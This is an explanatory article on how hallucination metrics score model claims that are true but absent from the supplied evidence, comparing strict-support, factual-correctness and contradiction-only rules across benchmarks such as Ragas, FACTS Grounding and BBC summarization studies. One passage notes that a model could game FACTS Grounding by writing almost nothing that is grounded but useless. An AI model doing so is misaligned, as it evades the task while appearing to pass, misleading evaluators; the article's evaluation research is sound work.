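# How to score a model's claims that are true or believed but absent from the evidence it was given

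## What can a claim be checked against when the evidence does not mention it?

Large language models generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People often give a model material to work from, such as a report to summarize, a page of search results, or a machine's log. Researchers commonly use "hallucination" for two separate faults in the model's answer. A statement may have no basis in the material, or it may be false. These faults often occur together, but either can occur alone.

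Suppose a model has to write a short note about Marie Curie from a single sentence, which says that she received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. The model might add that she received the Chemistry prize in 1911, which is true, or that she received the Peace Prize in 1921, which is false. The sentence doesn't support or contradict either claim. The model might also date the physics prize to 1905, which does contradict the sentence. A reader who knows some history of science would accept the 1911 claim and reject the other two, but a reader who has only the sentence could reject only the 1905 date.

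*Supplied evidence* means only the text, data or record in the model's input for the task. A claim is *supported* if the evidence states it or if it follows from the evidence, *contradicted* if it and the evidence cannot both be true, and *absent* if it is neither. An absent claim may be true or false. The claims about the chemistry prize and the Peace Prize are both absent.

### Evidence, world and belief

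One can check a claim against the supplied evidence, against the world, or against what the model itself believes.

A claim that the evidence does not mention can be checked against an outside source, such as an encyclopedia, a set of reference answers or an expert, but that source can be incomplete or wrong. Checking whether a claim matches the evidence takes only the evidence and a careful reader. Some researchers use this difference to separate factuality from hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows earlier work in holding that factuality needs an outside authority, while hallucination depends on whether the answer matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, take a similar view and add that the outside authority can be hard to define and at times controversial.

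The 1911 date may have come from the model's *parametric knowledge*, meaning what it can produce from its trained weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without reading it in the input. This knowledge may be wrong or out of date. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That was correct until Paris held the Games in 2024.

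*Retrieval-augmented generation* is a common way to work around stale or missing knowledge. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input as supplied evidence. The model still has its parametric knowledge, however, so an answer can draw on both, and a fluent paragraph does not show which parts came from which.

A model's belief can't be looked up, so here it means what the model answers consistently when asked neutrally. This definition makes no claim about the model's inner life. To measure belief, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, asked a model the same factual question three times without pressure toward any answer, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. They recorded "no belief" if the answers disagreed or the model lacked the knowledge. They also avoided prompts that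 announce new evidence, because such prompts may change the belief being tested. For the Curie note, this means asking about the chemistry prize in a fresh conversation, without the source sentence.

The three standards come apart in almost every combination. The last column of the table supposes a particular model in each row.

| Claim in the note | Supplied evidence | World | Model's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
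| Physics prize in 1903 | supported | true | believed |
| Chemistry prize in 1911 | absent | true | believed |
| Chemistry prize in 1911, from a model that gives 1908, 1911 and 1913 on three neutral askings | absent | true | no belief: a lucky guess |
| Peace Prize in 1921 | absent | false | believed, wrongly |
| Physics prize in 1905 | contradicted | false | not believed: a slip |
| Physics prize in 1905, copied from a source that misprints the year | supported | false | not believed |
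| Physics prize in 1903, against the same misprint | contradicted | true | believed |

Anyone who checked the lucky guess in an encyclopedia would mark it correct. They would have to ask the model the same question several times to find that it had no settled answer and might have written 1913 the next time.

When the evidence is wrong, a true claim can contradict it. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of an input that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the input. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues start with a passage that puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character without a real address. The researchers write that someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while someone who works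 on general questions might not. They propose that every test should declare its reference and a *conflict policy*, a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree.

That remedy works for the Google and Holmes cases but does less for Curie, because the 1911 claim conflicts with nothing. Liu and colleagues allow a claim to be true, false or unknown relative to the declared reference. Under their scheme, the claim about the chemistry prize is unknown if the reference is the one sentence and true if the reference also includes general knowledge, so someone still has to choose the reference.

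### Why "not supported" is weaker than "contradicted"

The usual tool for comparing a claim with a text is *natural language inference*, a task in which a person or program reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* means that the premise rules it out, and *neutral* means that the premise leaves it open. With the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and absent. Entailment is looser than logical proof, because it requires only that a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true. It may also hold in only one direction: that Curie received the physics prize in 1903 entails that she received a Nobel Prize, but not the reverse.

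In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) use symbols for the relations between a reference *R* and a claim *c*. *R* ⊨ *c* means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* means that it contradicts the claim. "Not supported" is *R* ⊭ *c*, which is strictly weaker than *R* ⊨ ¬*c*. An absent claim is neither supported nor contradicted, so it satisfies both *R* ⊭ *c* and *R* ⊭ ¬*c*.

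The source sentence is true in many possible histories of the world. Curie has a Nobel Prize in all of them, so that claim is supported. Her 1903 prize arrived in 1905 in none of them, so that claim is contradicted. She won the chemistry prize in 1911 in some of them but not in others, and we can't tell from the sentence which kind we live in. The same is true of the claim that she won the Peace Prize. A checker that finds no support for a claim therefore learns only that the evidence doesn't establish it, not whether it is true. Even a checker that judges entailment perfectly would need information from outside the sentence to tell whether the chemistry prize came in 1911 or 1921.

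*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) notes that two sentences may contradict each other if they report the same event, but be neutral if they report different ones. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) repeats its example of boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic, reports that conflict only if there was one boat. The Curie case has the same ambiguity. A person can win the physics prize twice, as John Bardeen did, so "she received a physics prize in 1905" is strictly compatible with the source sentence, while "she received her first physics prize in 1905" is not. In practice most readers assume one event, and the 2017 study found, to its researchers' surprise, that annotators agreed well even on abstract writing.

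It also matters whether the evidence is presented as complete. A page headed "All of Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes" that listed only her 1903 prize would contradict the claim that she won the chemistry prize. A sentence that only mentions the 1903 prize does not contradict it, because it isn't presented as a full list.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Much of the literature uses an older pair of terms from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if the summary misrepresents material in the article, and *extrinsic* if it adds material that is not there. One article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added the correct year, "2016", which was extrinsic even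 though the journalist's own summary also included it.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, tightened the terms into the form that most people now cite. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is output that the source can neither support nor contradict. "Extrinsic" here means the same as "absent", and Ji and colleagues point out that such output is "not always erroneous" and can even help by supplying background. The word still carries suspicion, which had some basis in 2020, when Maynez and colleagues judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample to be wrong. That finding describes the summarizers of the time and is not part of the definition.

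Later papers redefined the terms again. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) reserves "extrinsic" for output that cannot be verified from the source or from external knowledge bases. The claim about the 1911 chemistry prize would not qualify, since any encyclopedia confirms it. Bang and colleagues define "extrinsic" relative to the model's training data, and let "intrinsic" cover content that the input does not support as well as content that contradicts it. On their definitions the 1911 claim is not extrinsic, because the training data surely contains it, but it is probably intrinsic in a task confined to the source sentence. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) labels a claim that its references can neither support nor refute a "factual fabrication". The study describes its labels as proxies relative to the references, but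 a reader who sees only the label will think the claim was found to be false.

### Where absence begins

Few sentences in a real answer are as clearly absent from the evidence as the chemistry prize. Paraphrases are easy to judge. "Curie won the physics Nobel in 1903" changes the words and adds nothing. Arithmetic is also safe if the given figures are enough to determine the result. If the evidence adds that Curie was born in 1867, it follows that she was 35 or 36 when she received the prize. She was 36, but establishing that requires her birthday and the date of the award, which the evidence doesn't give.

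Annotators start to disagree when an inference relies on common knowledge. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of labels for such inferences. In one of its documents, the golfer Jack Nicklaus puts on a green jacket six times, and a model summarized this as him winning the Masters Tournament six times. The inference is sound only to a reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. Another document mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, which the summary calls the 2014 prize. Every annotator in an earlier dataset had marked that summary sentence as consistent with its source, although the year does not appear in the source.

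Ding and colleagues write *D* for the document and *E* for knowledge of the world, excluding knowledge of the language itself. A sentence *s* is *Out-Dependent* if the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do (*D* ⊭ *s* and *E* ∪ *D* ⊨ *s*). It is *Fabricated* if the two together do not imply it and the document does not contradict it. Two graduate students used this scheme to label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries and found 61% explicitly supported, 13% supported by implication, 12% fabricated and 9% Out-Dependent. For GPT-5, the newest of the models, 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 16% were in the undecided group, which is almost entirely Out-Dependent. How the undecided sentences are scored would therefore affect GPT-5's result more than all its unfaithful sentences combined.

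A weakness of the Out-Dependent class is that its formula groups together two kinds of addition. The claim about the green jacket depends on both the document and an outside fact, while the claim about the chemistry prize depends only on an outside fact and would be true whatever the document said. A reader might reasonably accept the first kind and object to the second.

Interpretation raises a further difficulty, because the material for it is all in the evidence and the conclusion is not. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CogniBench*, separate *factual statements*, which restate the context, from *cognitive statements*, which infer, explain or evaluate. They borrowed a test for cognitive statements from the way courts treat circumstantial evidence, and their annotators apply it in steps:

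- Is the statement rational, meaning plausible even without direct evidence? If not, it is *misleading*.
- Is it grounded, so that the context supports it? If not, it is *speculative*.
- Is it unequivocal, with no other reasonable reading? If so it gets that name, and otherwise it is *reliable*.

One context, for instance, covers the American footballer Brandon Pettigrew's eight seasons and a later arrest. The model added that leaving professional sport can be hard for many players. The annotators called this speculative because it was sensible but did not appear in the context. When another model's answer described a state highway as an important route, they called it reliable, since the context shows which communities the road serves but "important" is a judgement. The stepwise test raised the annotators' agreement to 96.2%, from 91.5% when they chose among the classes directly.

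Across 2,516 sentences, Tang and colleagues marked 13.9% of the factual statements as invented and 64.8% of the cognitive ones as hallucinations. The 64.8% consists of 62.2% speculative statements and 2.6% misleading ones, so a scorer who required only plausibility would report 2.6%. The dialogues drew on Wikipedia passages and came mainly from a late-2023 version of GPT-4, so the rates are no guide to current models. Tang and colleagues suggest setting the standard according to use, with plausibility enough for a fictional character and the strictest test for a medical system.

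Advice is neither true nor false, so one can check only the claims it rests on. "Read about her chemistry as well," for example, rests on the claim that Curie did notable work in chemistry. In CogniBench, a model urged visitors to a town in Washington State to explore its beautiful natural surroundings, and the annotators marked the sentence as misleading because the model had made up the claim that the surroundings were beautiful. An offer such as "would you like to learn more?" rests on no claim, and Ding and colleagues set such sentences aside as having no factual content.

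Statements about the evidence itself need separate handling. "The source does not mention a chemistry prize" is true of the Curie sentence and should count as supported, because anyone can confirm it by reading the whole source. A program that looks for a passage that entails the statement will find none, and may mark it as unsupported. "Curie never won a chemistry prize" looks similar, but it is a claim about the world that is false and absent from the evidence.

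## How do existing scoring rules treat a true claim that the evidence lacks?

Scoring rules differ on whether a true claim that is absent from the evidence counts as an error. Under the *strict-support rule*, every claim that the evidence does not support is an error, even if it is true. Under the *factual-correctness rule*, a claim is an error only if it contradicts the reference or is false in the world. The *separate-label rule* gives true absent claims their own label, so that a scorer can count them or leave them out. RAGTruth and FaithBench, two collections of model outputs with human annotations, have such labels. The names of published metrics, such as "faithfulness", "grounding" and "hallucination", do not reliably indicate which rule a metric uses.

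### Two formulas

Valjakka and colleagues write the strict and the factual rule as formulas. They start from an answer *a*, the set of factual claims in it, and a reference *R*, which in their setting is the short answer key of a question-answering dataset. Both formulas give 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

```
y_faith(a, R) = 1[ ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊭ c ]

y_fact(a, R)  = 1[ ∃ c ∈ claims(a) : R ⊨ ¬c  ∨  (verifiable(c) ∧ ¬true(c)) ]
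```

The first formula gives 1 if the answer contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. The second gives 1 if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is verifiable but not true. A claim is verifiable if it states something specific, such as a date, name or number. It counts as true if an annotator judged it correct after checking the reference and, if that did not settle the matter, Wikipedia or the wider web.

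Valjakka and colleagues set out four cases. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris".

| Answer | Strict formula | Factual formula |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 0 |
| "Paris, founded in 1887" | 1 | 1 |
| "Lyon" | 1 | 1 |
| "Paris, which lies on the Seine" | 1 | 0 |

The formulas disagree only on the last answer, which is correct and adds something true that the answer key doesn't mention.

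As long as the reference is consistent, whenever the factual formula gives 1, the strict one does too, because contradicted claims and false details missing from the reference are both unsupported by it. This holds even if the reference contains a mistake, since an annotator who looks there first will find the mistaken claim confirmed and pass it. The two rules therefore differ only when an answer has at least one claim that is absent from the reference and none that are contradicted or false. Usually the absent claim is true. The factual formula also accepts claims too vague to check, such as "Paris, a city with a special atmosphere", which the four cases don't cover.

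Researchers sometimes apply the strict rule without having chosen it. Valjakka and colleagues found that several papers on hallucination detectors label answers by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference, and accept those that score above a cut-off such as 0.3 or 0.5. A true elaboration can push the score below the cut-off by adding words that the reference lacks. Valjakka and colleagues object to using strict labels in benchmarks that set out to measure factual correctness, though they accept that strict support is often the right target for summaries and retrieval-augmented generation.

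### What happens when only "false" counts

Liu and colleagues build the reference and the conflict policy into a formal definition with four parts:

- A *reference world* *W* consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction (instructions, dialogue, logs), and rules about which combinations are admissible.
- A *view* *V* picks out the part of that world that is relevant to the input and that the model is supposed to have access to.
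- A *conflict policy* *P* settles which source wins when two disagree.
- A *truth function* *T* assigns each claim in the output one of three values: true, false or unknown.

An output hallucinates if and only if *T* gives "false" for at least one of its claims, so a claim with the value "unknown" carries no penalty.

If the reference world contains only the sentence about Curie's physics prize, her 1911 chemistry prize is unknown and therefore not a hallucination. The imaginary 1921 Peace Prize is also unknown, so it passes too. On this reading, the definition is a third rule that counts only contradictions as hallucinations. It is more lenient than factual correctness and far more lenient than strict support. This fits poorly with the definition's aim of unifying the existing ones, because Liu and colleagues describe early work on summarization as counting unsupported passages even when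 they were factually correct.

One can close the gap by assuming that the document is complete. In their summarization example, Liu and colleagues list a rule that the source article is a "complete and authoritative description of the events". Under this rule, which logicians call the closed-world assumption, whatever the article leaves out did not happen. The claim that Curie won a chemistry prize then counts as false, so the definition agrees with the strict rule about it. But they disagree about denials. If the single sentence about Curie is taken as complete, "Curie never won a chemistry prize" counts as true, although the sentence doesn't support it and she did win one.

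The following table works through these options for the Curie sentence. Only the value "false" makes an output a hallucination.

| Reference world | "Chemistry prize in 1911" | "Peace Prize in 1921" | "Never won a chemistry prize" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, not assumed complete | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| The sentence, assumed complete | false | false | true |
| The sentence and general knowledge | true | false | false |
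| *Strict-support rule, for comparison* | error | error | error |

None of the three worlds reproduces the strict rule. The third gives the same verdicts as factual correctness.

It is hard to tell which reading Liu and colleagues intend for summaries, because their example barely distinguishes between the readings. In the example, an article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive blamed supply problems. The model's summary says she praised the company's strong performance, which Liu and colleagues mark as false because it conflicts with her talk of a shortfall. But a chief executive can explain a shortfall and still praise her company, so a strict reader might call the claim absent from the article instead. Marking it false makes more sense if the article is treated as complete.

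In their example of retrieval-augmented generation, a retrieved page describes Freedonia as a fictional country from a 1933 Marx Brothers film, with no real capital. The model's answer gives a capital and a population of two million. They label the capital false, which makes the answer a hallucination, and the population unknown. If the model had given only the population, the answer would not have counted as a hallucination under their definition, even though the model had apparently made the number up.

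Liu and colleagues hope to avoid most such doubts with benchmarks built on worlds whose full state is available to a program. In chess, for example, software can check any claim about which moves are legal. A tester could show the model the current board, hide the earlier moves, and ask how many pieces Black has lost to blunders. The model could at best guess the number from the board, but the program can look it up in the hidden record. Because this kind of test scores claims against the world and uses the supplied evidence only as the model's input, a lucky guess would count as true.

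### Metrics that require support

Strict support is easier to apply as a question about wording. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement *s* attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, *s*". If the source is a sentence that doesn't mention Curie's 1911 prize, it would be wrong to write "According to this sentence, Curie received the chemistry prize in 1911", even though she did.

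Their annotators first read the output without the source and say whether they can understand it, because they can't check a sentence if they don't know who "he" is. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports *all* the information in the output. They read each sentence in its context, so "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The source supports this claim because it gives his date of birth and the month of the release.

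Rashkin and colleagues' instructions to annotators include an example of a true claim that the source lacks. Someone asks when the New York subway opened, and the system answers "late 1904". The answer fails because the source gives only 1904, although the subway did open in late October of that year. Annotators cannot give credit for the true detail, since Rashkin and colleagues deliberately make no judgement about factuality. They also tell annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, which they regard as a separate task, so an answer that copies a misprint from the source passes.

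Opinions also fail if the source doesn't contain them. One sample answer calls Louis XIV a very good person, and the instructions mark it as not fully attributable. The same remark would probably pass under the factual formula of Valjakka and colleagues, because it is not a specific, checkable claim.

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, turned strict support into a fraction for systems that use retrieval-augmented generation. A language model first splits the answer into short statements. It then goes through them with the retrieved text in front of it and decides, yes or no, whether the text supports each one. Faithfulness is

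*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| is the number with a yes. A true addition, an invention and a contradiction all get the same no. The method needs no reference answer, so developers can run it on questions for which nobody has written one. For the same reason it cannot separate Curie's real chemistry prize from an imaginary Peace Prize.

Es and colleagues tested the metric on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, ChatGPT wrote one answer from the page and another without it, and human annotators chose the more faithful of the two. Ragas's scores matched the annotators' choices in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for a prompt that asked ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 10. The pages covered events after the model's reported training data ended, so the answers written without them can't have contained many true additions. The result shows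 that in 2023 Ragas could distinguish answers written with the page from those written without it, but it is much weaker evidence about how the metric handles an answer that is faithful except for a few correct facts from memory.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, applied strict support to long answers. Their benchmark has 1,719 prompts, each with a document, a request, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The scoring relies on *judges*, language models that label another model's claims under a written rule. One of the judge prompts has a label for each kind of sentence:

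- *supported*, if the document entails the sentence;
- *unsupported*, if it does not;
- *contradictory*, if the document shows the sentence to be false;
- *no_rad*, for sentences that need no source, such as greetings, questions and opinions.

In the prompt's example, the document states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. "Bananas are green" is labeled contradictory, and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is labeled unsupported. The judge must label a sentence "unsupported" unless it finds clear proof for or against it, and may use world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial".

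These labels separate absent claims from contradicted ones, but the final score does not. One ungrounded claim that carries information makes the whole response "not accurate", whether the document contradicts the claim or omits it. Two of the three judges used the four labels. The third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked each sentence only as accurate or inaccurate, because it agreed better with human annotators that way. No judge recorded whether an unsupported sentence was true.

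The strict rule is easier to justify here than in open-ended question answering, because the prompts forbid outside knowledge, so a model that adds a true fact has disobeyed an instruction. Jacovi and colleagues also anticipated that a model could easily cheat by writing almost nothing. For example, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully grounded in a financial report but useless to someone who asked for the reasons. They therefore count a response as inaccurate if all three judges agree that it doesn't address the request, which lowered the scores by 1% to 5%.

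### Metrics that let absent claims pass

Another metric called "faithfulness" treats absence in nearly the opposite way. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports scores from DeepEval, an evaluation tool whose faithfulness metric penalizes only claims that contradict the context. Answers based on retrieved passages scored between 0.893 and 0.902, depending on the search method. Answers written without passages scored 0.978, the highest in the comparison, because there was nothing for them to contradict. Those same answers should score 0 on the Ragas formula, because an empty context supports no statement.

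The study correctly calls the 0.978 an artifact. But it takes the other answers' high scores as a sign that its prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages, kept hallucination down. The metric can't support that conclusion, because an answer full of additions from the model's memory would score just as well if none of them contradicted a passage.

Rules can differ even within one leaderboard. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025) averages four tests into a single score. One is a second version of FACTS Grounding, where true additions from memory count against a model. Another, Parametric, has 2,104 factual questions that the model must answer from memory. A third lets the model search the web.

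The fourth, Multimodal, has about 1,500 questions about images. Annotators wrote a list of relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. An accurate answer must cover the essential facts and not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a model dates a Mexican locomotive to 1945, but the list gives 1949, and the judge rejects the answer. The model also places the locomotive's museum in Puebla, which the list doesn't mention, and the judge's explanation cites only the dates. Under this rule, a true addition isn't penalized, and neither is a false one that is too obscure for common knowledge to contradict. The rule therefore falls somewhere between checking factual correctness and only counting contradictions.

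Averaging the four tests hides which rule a model did well under. On Grounding, which measures whether a model stays within a document, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. On Parametric, they scored 30.7% and 76.4%. Their overall scores, 50.4 and 68.8, suggest a clear gap in factuality, but someone who needs a model to stay within a document would find no such gap on Grounding.

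LatticeFlow's *RAG Hallucination*, a metric on a commercial evaluation platform, is closer to the factual-correctness rule. A judge splits the answer into claims, checks each against the retrieved references, and then checks the unsupported ones against a prewritten target answer. A claim scores 0 if either the references or the target supports it, 0.5 if the references do not directly support it but it is partly correct by the target, and 1 if neither supports it. The hallucination score is the share of claims that fail both checks. LatticeFlow calls a correct claim that is missing from the references "self-knowledge" and considers it potentially acceptable.

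"Correct" here means that the target answer entails the claim, and a target answer usually covers only the question. If someone asks when Curie won the physics prize and the target is "in 1903", the references and the target may both omit her 1911 chemistry prize. A claim about that prize would then score 1, the same as the claim about the imaginary Peace Prize. So the metric matches the factual-correctness rule only if the target includes the true additions that models make. It also doesn't separate absent claims from contradicted ones. In LatticeFlow's example, a model gives a company's return on equity as 21.4% when the figure in the references is 28.6%, and the claim gets the same score as one that the references don't address.

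### One answer under every rule

Suppose that the supplied evidence is this passage: "Marie Curie worked in Paris with her husband, Pierre. In 1903 she received the Nobel Prize in Physics, which she shared with him and with Henri Becquerel, for research on radiation." A model writes a note with ten claims:

- Six are supported: she worked in Paris, her husband was Pierre, she received a Nobel Prize in Physics, she shared it with Pierre, she shared it with Becquerel, and it was for research on radiation.
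- Two are absent and true: she was born in Warsaw, and she received the chemistry prize in 1911.
- One is absent and false: she received the Peace Prize in 1921.
- One is contradicted and false: the physics prize came in 1905.

| Rule | Claims counted as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict support | Warsaw, chemistry prize, Peace Prize, 1905 | 4 of 10, or 40% |
| Factual correctness | Peace Prize, 1905 | 2 of 10, or 20% |
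| Contradictions only | 1905 | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| True absent claims left out of the count | Peace Prize, 1905 | 2 of 8, or 25% |
| All absent claims left out of the count | 1905 | 1 of 7, or 14% |

The Ragas faithfulness score is 6 out of 10, which corresponds to the 40% in the first row. DeepEval's rule gives the 10%. LatticeFlow's metric gives 20% if the target answer mentions both Warsaw and the chemistry prize, 30% if it mentions one of them, and 40% if it mentions neither. The model, its note and the judgement of each claim are the same throughout.

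The last two rows show that the rate depends on how a scorer treats the claims that get a separate label. An accepted claim stays in the denominator, so the rate is 20% if the scorer accepts the two true additions and 25% if it removes them. Removing only the true ones also requires knowing which they are, and that can't be determined from the passage. Labels like those of FACTS Grounding are therefore enough to compute the 14% rate but not the 25% rate.

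All these rates depend on how one divides the text into claims. "She received the chemistry prize in 1911" could be one claim or two (that she received the prize, and that it came in 1911). If it is two, the note has eleven claims, the strict error rate rises to 5 in 11, or 45%, and the factual one falls to 2 in 11, or 18%. Valjakka and colleagues treat the division into claims as an idealization rather than a step that anyone carries out, and their formulas need only one bad claim. A metric like Ragas has to divide the text, and its prompt specifies only "one or more statements" from each sentence.

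### What a whole-answer label hides

Ragas and LatticeFlow report a share of claims. The two formulas, Liu and colleagues' definition, the attribution test and FACTS Grounding each produce one verdict for the whole answer. Rashkin and colleagues chose a single verdict to keep the task simple for annotators, and they accept that some uses would need finer measures.

The note about Curie fails under all of these rules because it contains a contradiction, which is enough to fail it under even the most lenient rule. The claim-level rates range from 10% to 40%, but the rules appear to agree if one looks only at the verdicts. The verdicts differ only if one removes the errors one at a time, starting with the worst.

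| The note | Strict support | Factual correctness | Contradictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | fails (40%) | fails (20%) | fails (10%) |
| Without the 1905 date | fails (33%) | fails (11%) | passes (0%) |
| Also without the Peace Prize | fails (25%) | passes (0%) | passes (0%) |
| Also without Warsaw and the chemistry prize | passes (0%) | passes (0%) | passes (0%) |

The note in the third row contains nothing false, but it gets the same strict verdict as the original, which contains two falsehoods. Comparing strict whole-answer scores would therefore show no difference between a model that writes notes like the original and one that writes notes like the third.

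A whole-answer label can also exaggerate the difference between rules. If 100 answers each contain 19 supported claims and one true addition, the strict rule counts 5% of claims as errors and the factual rule counts none. When whole answers are scored instead, the strict rule fails all 100 and the factual rule fails none. The two rules can therefore seem to agree completely or not at all, depending on how the errors are spread across answers, which a per-answer rate does not show.

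## How far do hallucination rates move when true additions are allowed?

When true claims that are absent from the evidence stop counting as errors, the drop in the error rate depends on how often a model makes claims beyond its evidence and how often those claims are true.

Four sets of human labels, published between 2020 and 2024, can be used to score the same outputs with true additions either counted as errors or allowed. Allowing them removes between a few percent and almost half of the errors, depending on the set. All four sets cover models that are now old, so the rates are out of date, but they still show what makes the drop large or small.

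### One-sentence summaries of BBC news

Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from a collection of BBC stories. Each story comes with a one-sentence introduction by its journalist, which serves as the reference summary. Four systems also summarized every article:

- PTGEN, a recurrent network that can copy words from the article;
- TCONVS2S, a convolutional network;
- TRANS2S, which uses the Transformer design behind today's language models;
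- BERTS2S, also a Transformer, and the only one of the four that started from a model already trained on a large body of general text.

Three annotators read each article with its summary and marked any words that the article didn't support. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one of the same words. In a second round, three annotators judged whether the summaries with marked words were true, and they could consult Wikipedia and Google as well as the article. A summary counted as factual only if all three found support for everything in it. Maynez and colleagues left the journalists' summaries out of this round because they presumed them to be true.

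| Summaries by | Faithful to the article | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 26.9% | 34.7% |
| PTGEN | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| TCONVS2S | 21.5% | 26.9% |
| TRANS2S | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Journalists | 23.1% | not assessed |

Allowing true additions helps BERTS2S most. Its lead over PTGEN grows from 2.2 points to 7.4, probably because its earlier training gave it background knowledge. PTGEN's lead over TCONVS2S shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.4.

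The journalists rank third of five under the strict rule, behind two of the models. They knew the story when they wrote its introduction, so their sentence often contains details that the article doesn't repeat. The 23.1% is a sensible measure of support, but it doesn't measure how often BBC journalists get things wrong.

Maynez and colleagues also report that allowing true additions reverses the ranking of two models. PTGEN has slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic hallucinations than BERTS2S, 63.3% against 64.1%, but BERTS2S has fewer once the true ones are allowed. The paper's text describes 6.6% of BERTS2S's hallucinations as factual, compared with 2.2% of PTGEN's, but according to the appendix these are percentages of all 500 summaries. Subtracting them confirms the reversal, leaving 57.5% for BERTS2S and 61.1% for PTGEN.

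The denominator also affects their finding that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. For BERTS2S, 6.6 out of 64.1 is 10.3%, so the erroneous share is just under 90%. For the four systems together it is about 94%. The annotators judged whole summaries, so neither figure is the share of *additions* that were false. For example, a fifth system, which the human study left out, correctly added the year 2016 to the story about the London mayoral election but also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. The invented name would have made the entire summary erroneous.

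Requiring all three annotators to agree affects the results more than allowing true additions does. By the unanimous count, about 1,531 of the 2,000 machine summaries contained a hallucination, but 1,869 went into the second round, presumably because one annotator's mark was enough to send a summary there. If one mark were also enough to count a summary as hallucinated, the faithful share for the four systems together would fall from 23% to under 7%, a larger change than allowing true additions makes for any one system.

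Maynez and colleagues consider hallucinations acceptable if they make for better summaries that are factual given the article and background knowledge. They give the example of sports reports, which are livelier when the writer knows the game. They also warn against relying only on an automatic test of whether the article entails the summary, because a system could get a perfect score by copying the article's first sentence. They recommend combining the test with a comparison to a reference summary.

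Used with that caution, the test did little harm to true additions. When an entailment classifier chose among the four systems' summaries for each article, the share of faithful summaries rose to 31.5%, and the share that were faithful or factual rose to 38.6%. Unfaithful but factual summaries made up 7.1%, compared with 7.8% for BERTS2S alone.

### Names, dates and numbers

Cao, Dong and Cheung reached a much more favourable result with articles from the same BBC collection in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). They labelled the 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries by BART, a newer pre-trained model. Annotators checked each entity against the article and, if it wasn't there, searched the web. In one summary, BART expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President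 Jean-Claude Juncker", correctly adding his title and first name.

| Label | Entities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Absent and factual | 441 | 15.5% |
| Absent and not factual | 421 | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 55 | 1.9% |

Allowing true additions roughly halves the error rate, from 32.3% under the strict rule to 16.8% under the factual one. Cao and colleagues conclude that more than half of the hallucinated entities were factual. This holds if the 55 misrepresentations are left out, as they were in the experiments (51%), but not if they are included (48%). They also counted an entity as non-factual if they found nothing online to prove or disprove it, which slightly lowers the factual share.

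Cao and colleagues found that almost half of the additions were true, while Maynez and colleagues found about a tenth at best. BART being a better model may explain some of the difference, but much of it comes from what they counted. If a summary adds a correct first name and a wrong city, Cao and colleagues record one true addition and one false one, while Maynez and colleagues record an erroneous summary. The units also differ in size. The passages that annotators marked in BERTS2S's summaries averaged six words, enough to describe an event, while an entity may be only a first name. A model can more easily supply "Jean-Claude" from memory than guess what happened at a meeting. Because the two studies differ in model, unit and kind of claim, we can't tell how much each contributed.

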